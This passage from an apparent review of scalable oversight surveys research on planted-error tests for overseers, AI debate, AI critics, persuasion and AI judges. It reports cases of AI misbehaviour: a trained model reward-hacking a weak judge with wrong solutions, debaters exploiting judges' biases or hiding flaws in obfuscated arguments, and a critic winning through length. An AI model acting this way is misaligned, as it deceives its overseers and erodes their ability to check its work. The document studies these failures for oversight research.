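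People overseeing an AI system can catch its errors and still fall short of synergy. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, doctors with AI got 81% right while the system alone got 90%, although some of the doctors may well have caught the system's single error. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest a weaker standard, that people with AI should do no worse than people without it. Their participants failed to meet that standard too once the system became unreliable.

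The number of planted errors determines how much a test can show. If a regulator wants overseers to catch more than 80% of serious errors, and the test has 100 planted errors, overseers would have to catch at least 87 to pass. People whose true rate is only 80% would reach that score less than 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that they miss fewer than 1%, overseers would have to catch every one of about 300 planted errors. A hospital department may not be able to run a test of that size, but a provider with hundreds of customers could pool their results.

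The test should include both a sudden drop in the system's performance and occasional mistakes, since overseers may handle one and not the other. Someone other than the provider should choose the planted errors, because the provider has a reason to choose easy ones. The organisation would also have to repeat the test after major updates, because they can change the errors the system makes.

Testing overseers would also suit the Act's division of duties better than making them aware of automation bias does. The provider could supply realistic errors and software for inserting them, and the deployer could run the test with its own staff and workload. If the overseers failed, the deployer could give them more time, change the procedure or restrict the system to decisions where its mistakes do little harm. A notice about automation bias would give the deployer no reason to make these changes.

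## Whether AI assistance lets biased judges oversee stronger systems

Reviewers who miss too many planted errors might do better if another AI system showed them where to look. Recognising an error is often much easier than finding it. Someone working by hand could take a long time to discover that 8,633 isn't prime, but anyone told that it equals 89 × 97 can check with one multiplication. Similarly, a reviewer may read 2,000 lines of code without noticing a fault, then see it at once when given an input that crashes the program.

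Scalable oversight relies on people being able to check arguments they could never have come up with. If they can, they may be able to supervise systems that know far more than they do. But the help they get with checking also comes from AI systems, and a system that is good at exposing errors may be equally good at hiding them.

### How debate is supposed to work

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates it with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge doesn't know enough about either place to choose. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater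 replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater can't think of an answer, and loses.

The Alaska debater could instead have objected that Bali is too hot, and the Bali debater might have replied that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold. If the Alaska debater then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, the Bali debater could point out that it is January, and Alaska would lose again. A skilled debater foresees such exchanges and picks the most promising one, so a debater who loses with that one would probably have lost with the others too. The judge's verdict therefore reflects many arguments she never saw, even though she reads only one line of argument and checks a few facts.

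Developers could train both systems to win debates, much as they train systems to play Go. Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing strategy will then be to give true and useful answers. It should be if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because each debater improves its chance of winning by finding flaws in the other's case.

In a simple test of debate with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew to mark where things were, and one pixel that each debater could reveal at the end. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one pixel could settle it. But this result may not carry over to AI systems, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly and AI systems may not.

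### Which judges debate would help

Debate could also make a judge worse. Irving and Askell imagine a biased judge who will change her mind when someone points the bias out, so an honest debater can win her over. A second imagined judge has so much confirmation bias that he accepts misleading evidence for what he already believes and ignores any explanation of what is wrong with it, so the best way to win his vote is to exploit the bias. They therefore conjecture that debate would correct judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. They call this only an intuition, and warn that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

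The model of raters' choices used earlier can show how a threshold might arise. Let $a$ be the pull of the evidence towards the right answer, $b$ the pull of the judge's bias towards the wrong one, and $k$ the skill of the two debaters, who are equally good. The judge chooses correctly with probability

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(k(a-b))$$

Suppose $a-b$ is 0.2 for one judge and −0.2 for another. As the debaters' skill, $k$, rises from 1 to 10, the first judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 88%, while the second's falls from 45% to 12%. This assumes that skill makes debaters better at presenting evidence and at exploiting bias by the same factor. If skill helps more with evidence, even the second judge could improve.

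### Early experiments

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could show short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The expert argued for the wrong answer half the time.

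Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge in 40% of cases. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive passage from the consultant, whereas in a debate the opposing debater can quote it. When judges got debates wrong, the most common causes were the honest debater missing important evidence (46% of mistakes) and the judge overlooking a clear argument (38%). In 29% of mistakes, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

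Debates between copies of GPT-4 had no such advantage, partly because GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at lying. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported better results from AI debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

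Khan's team also tested what happens as the AI becomes more persuasive. They had it write several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the version most likely to convince a judge. When debaters argued against an opponent, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew. Judges became less accurate as consultants, who had no opponent, became more persuasive. The models were already good at arguing for the truth, so choosing the most convincing version mainly improved their arguments for wrong answers. The judges in this part of the study were AI systems, so it is uncertain whether people would respond the same way.

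In both studies the debaters knew something that the judge didn't, and they could prove it with quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but where judges could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in the reading experiments must therefore have come from judges receiving evidence they lacked, and a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it may benefit less.

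Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is much less reliable than most AI systems in use. GPT-4, for example, was right 75% of the time in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Michael and colleagues' judges scored 74% overall and about 60% with dishonest consultants, so they must have scored about 88% with honest ones. If the consultants had been honest 90% of the time and the judges had behaved the same way, consultancy would have scored about 85%, slightly more than debate. But judges would still have accepted about 40% of the wrong answers, whereas the wrong answer won only 16% of debates. Debate looks most useful to an organisation that wants protection against serious errors by a system that is usually right.

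### Judges who already have a view

The judges in the reading experiments had no opinions about the stories, which they had never read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested people on COVID-19, a subject on which many had strong views. The researchers recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease, such as how well homemade masks work. Each judge answered once, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite sides or a single copy that was wrong half the time, and then answered again.

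Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The abstract says debate helped people with mainstream views most, by 15.2 points, and sceptics by 4.7. Those figures compare final accuracy with debate to final accuracy with consultancy, and the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The mainstream group's figure is larger mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

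So people whose general view of the subject was wrong gained as much from debate as people whose view was right. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the threshold conjecture, because even the sceptics initially got 62% of the claims right. A better test would use questions that judges usually get wrong at first.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to this. They picked ten little-known scientific and technological developments and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about the subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

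That result is only weak evidence that the debate helped. If the debate had just confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 90 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing with any confidence. But a separate group who read debates before discussing them with others went from 52.0% to 63.0%, which makes it more likely that the debates did help.

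The table shows the final accuracy of human judges in all four studies. The tasks differ, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Study | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

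Debate leads consultancy by about ten points in every row except the one with GPT-4. The gap in the last row has a margin of error of about 15 points, so that study alone doesn't show that debate works better, though its result fits the pattern of the others.

Debate also improved judges' sense of how likely they were to be right. In Rahman's study, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges heard only one adviser. If we treat confidence ratings as probabilities, always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Because confidence tracked accuracy, groups did best when confident judges' votes counted for more, reaching 65.3% accuracy. Having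 judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% afterwards).

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes (2020) worked on debates between people and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater tells a judge who can't follow the computer's method that such a number is prime. The liar divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of the 100 claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but neither debater knows which claim it is. If the rules require the honest debater to name the false claim, she has a 1% chance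 of naming the right one.

This breaks the reasoning behind debate, because refuting the lie has become much harder than telling it. Confirmation bias could make the problem worse, since a judge who checked a few steps would find nothing wrong with them and might become more confident in the conclusion.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find a flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a question that a person can settle.

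In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If we treat the claims as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

which is far too low to accept the conclusion. The prover could rescue its argument by showing that a particular estimate should be higher, but it doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it has no good basis for choosing. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

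The same rule could also make the estimator reject a sound argument, if all 100 steps were true but nobody could be more than 99% sure of any of them. At 99.9% per step, the probability that every step is true would be 90%. The proof that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates. It is unclear how many questions that matter for AI safety have such arguments. The protocol is also designed for the debaters' limits, not the judge's biases, so a person who consistently gets the last, small question wrong can still decide the debate wrongly.

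### Critiques written by AI

Full debates may be unnecessary if a single list of objections provides most of the benefit. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that the summaries' writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their work was harder to criticise, so AI help has to improve just to keep pace with the models being judged.

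AI critics also report problems that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model to find mistakes in code. It found more of them than paid human reviewers did, but some of the bugs it reported weren't real. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

As with the automatic screen described earlier, most of a critic's objections are false alarms when faulty work is rare. If 1% of programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 80% of those and to 20% of sound ones, only about 4% of its objections are justified, and reviewers would soon start to ignore them. A critic can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer something to check, such as an input that should make the program fail. The reviewer can then dismiss a false alarm in seconds without deciding how far to trust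 the critic.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when objections help AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of the five combinations of models, judges did better with a critic than with the proposer alone. They endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct solutions as without a critic. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

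In the other two combinations the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less when a critic was present, and took its opinion as evidence instead of verifying it. With only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes. But the second is familiar from research on people, who may also check less when a machine has already checked for them. An organisation could test for it by giving reviewers some wrong critiques and counting how many they reject.

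### Whether AI exploits bias instead of correcting it

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether debaters can win by targeting a judge's biases. Two language models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style, for example repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, using jargon, committing logical fallacies or arguing at greater length. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty.

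The manipulative style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. All four styles had effects of similar size, but each had too few judges to confirm its effect individually. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had been manipulative, and those who could were less likely to vote for it.

An effect of 8.6 points would be serious if it applied to many verdicts used for training, but two features of the experiment make it hard to say how large the effect would be in a real debate. First, the researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the ones they tested were unusually effective. Second, debate is partly meant to expose such tricks, but the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the honest debater had no chance to tell the judge that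 a piece of jargon meant nothing or that an argument was circular.

Judges were also much more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the culprits who were accused first may have been easier to identify. Testing this would require running the same debates with the order reversed.

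The models in that experiment used manipulative styles because the researchers told them to. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can also discover a judge's weakness during training. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy didn't collapse. The model's best accuracy during training was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was rewarded for answers that a computer had confirmed as correct.

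That success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that systems trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they admit that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. The limit also worked only because they had noticed which bias the critic was exploiting. A subtler bias would be harder to notice on tasks where nobody can measure the true accuracy.

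#### Persuasion and correction

Human judges may not withstand such pressure any better, since AI systems are now very good at persuading people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In earlier research on political arguments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, though a persuasive argument can still be accurate.

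Conversation with AI can also correct beliefs that people hold strongly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and then had GPT-4 Turbo respond to their reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted for at least two months. This is strong evidence that facts can move people who are attached to a conclusion. The model could reply to the evidence each person found convincing, which few people have the patience and knowledge to do.

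In later experiments, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it as it was at reducing belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions offer a comparison closer to oversight. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. In those sessions, judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, 51% of judges who started out right gave up the right answer, rising to 60% among those with mainstream views. Debate reduced this danger. People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

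A judge who wants to benefit from AI's persuasiveness also needs protection against it, and the best-tested protection is an equally persuasive opponent. Current experiments may make that protection look stronger than it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters are less persuasive when they argue against what they believe. Developers train today's models to be honest, which may weaken their arguments for answers they would normally reject. A system that had learned to lie well would be a harder test.

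### Replacing the human judge with an AI judge

Developers already use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. An AI judge doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. But it makes systematic errors, some of which resemble human biases.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Some models also seemed to prefer their own answers, although the data were too limited to be sure. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) later found better evidence for this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Training models to better recognise their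 own writing increased their preference for it.

Some of these biases are easier to remove from a machine than from a person. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, once with the order of the debaters reversed, and averaged the results. A person couldn't judge the debate afresh after already reading it. A word limit can reduce a preference for length, as long as it leaves enough room for the argument.

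A judge's preference for its own output is harder to remove, because swapping the order has no effect on it. Using a judge from another developer helps if the two models make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones, since developers train on much of the same text, including text written by other AI systems. Asking one model many times doesn't solve the problem either. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from the same judge on each solution, which reduces noise, but the model they trained without a critic still learned to exploit the errors that all eight verdicts shared.

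AI judges have also benefited from debate less consistently than people. In Carro and colleagues' study, when the judges were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models knew most of the answers beforehand, so they are poor stand-ins for a judge who knows much less than the debaters.

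The researchers then instructed AI judges to begin with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. The threshold conjecture predicts this pattern. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief, so debate doesn't amplify every judge's errors. A model may also keep its assigned belief because it is following instructions instead of weighing the evidence, whereas a person with a false belief has no such instructions to follow.

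It is also unclear whether AI judges are more accurate than people. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were right 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the best AI judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with no special instructions scored 69.8%, almost the same as people's 70.1%. AI judges told to imitate a person with a particular background and set of beliefs scored 78.5%. But that study's claims about COVID-19 came from published research, so the AI judges' training data may have included some of the answers.

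Like any panel, a panel of AI judges is weakened when its members share a bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When the copies discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and copies with the right answer switched more often than copies with the wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personal backgrounds in their instructions, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion.

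People and AI judges probably make different mistakes, so combining them could help more than adding more of either. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss debates with two AI models. Accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But each model was instructed to defend one of the two answers, so the person was in effect listening to another debate. The experiment did not test combining independent verdicts from people and AI judges, although voting had worked better than discussion when all the judges were human.
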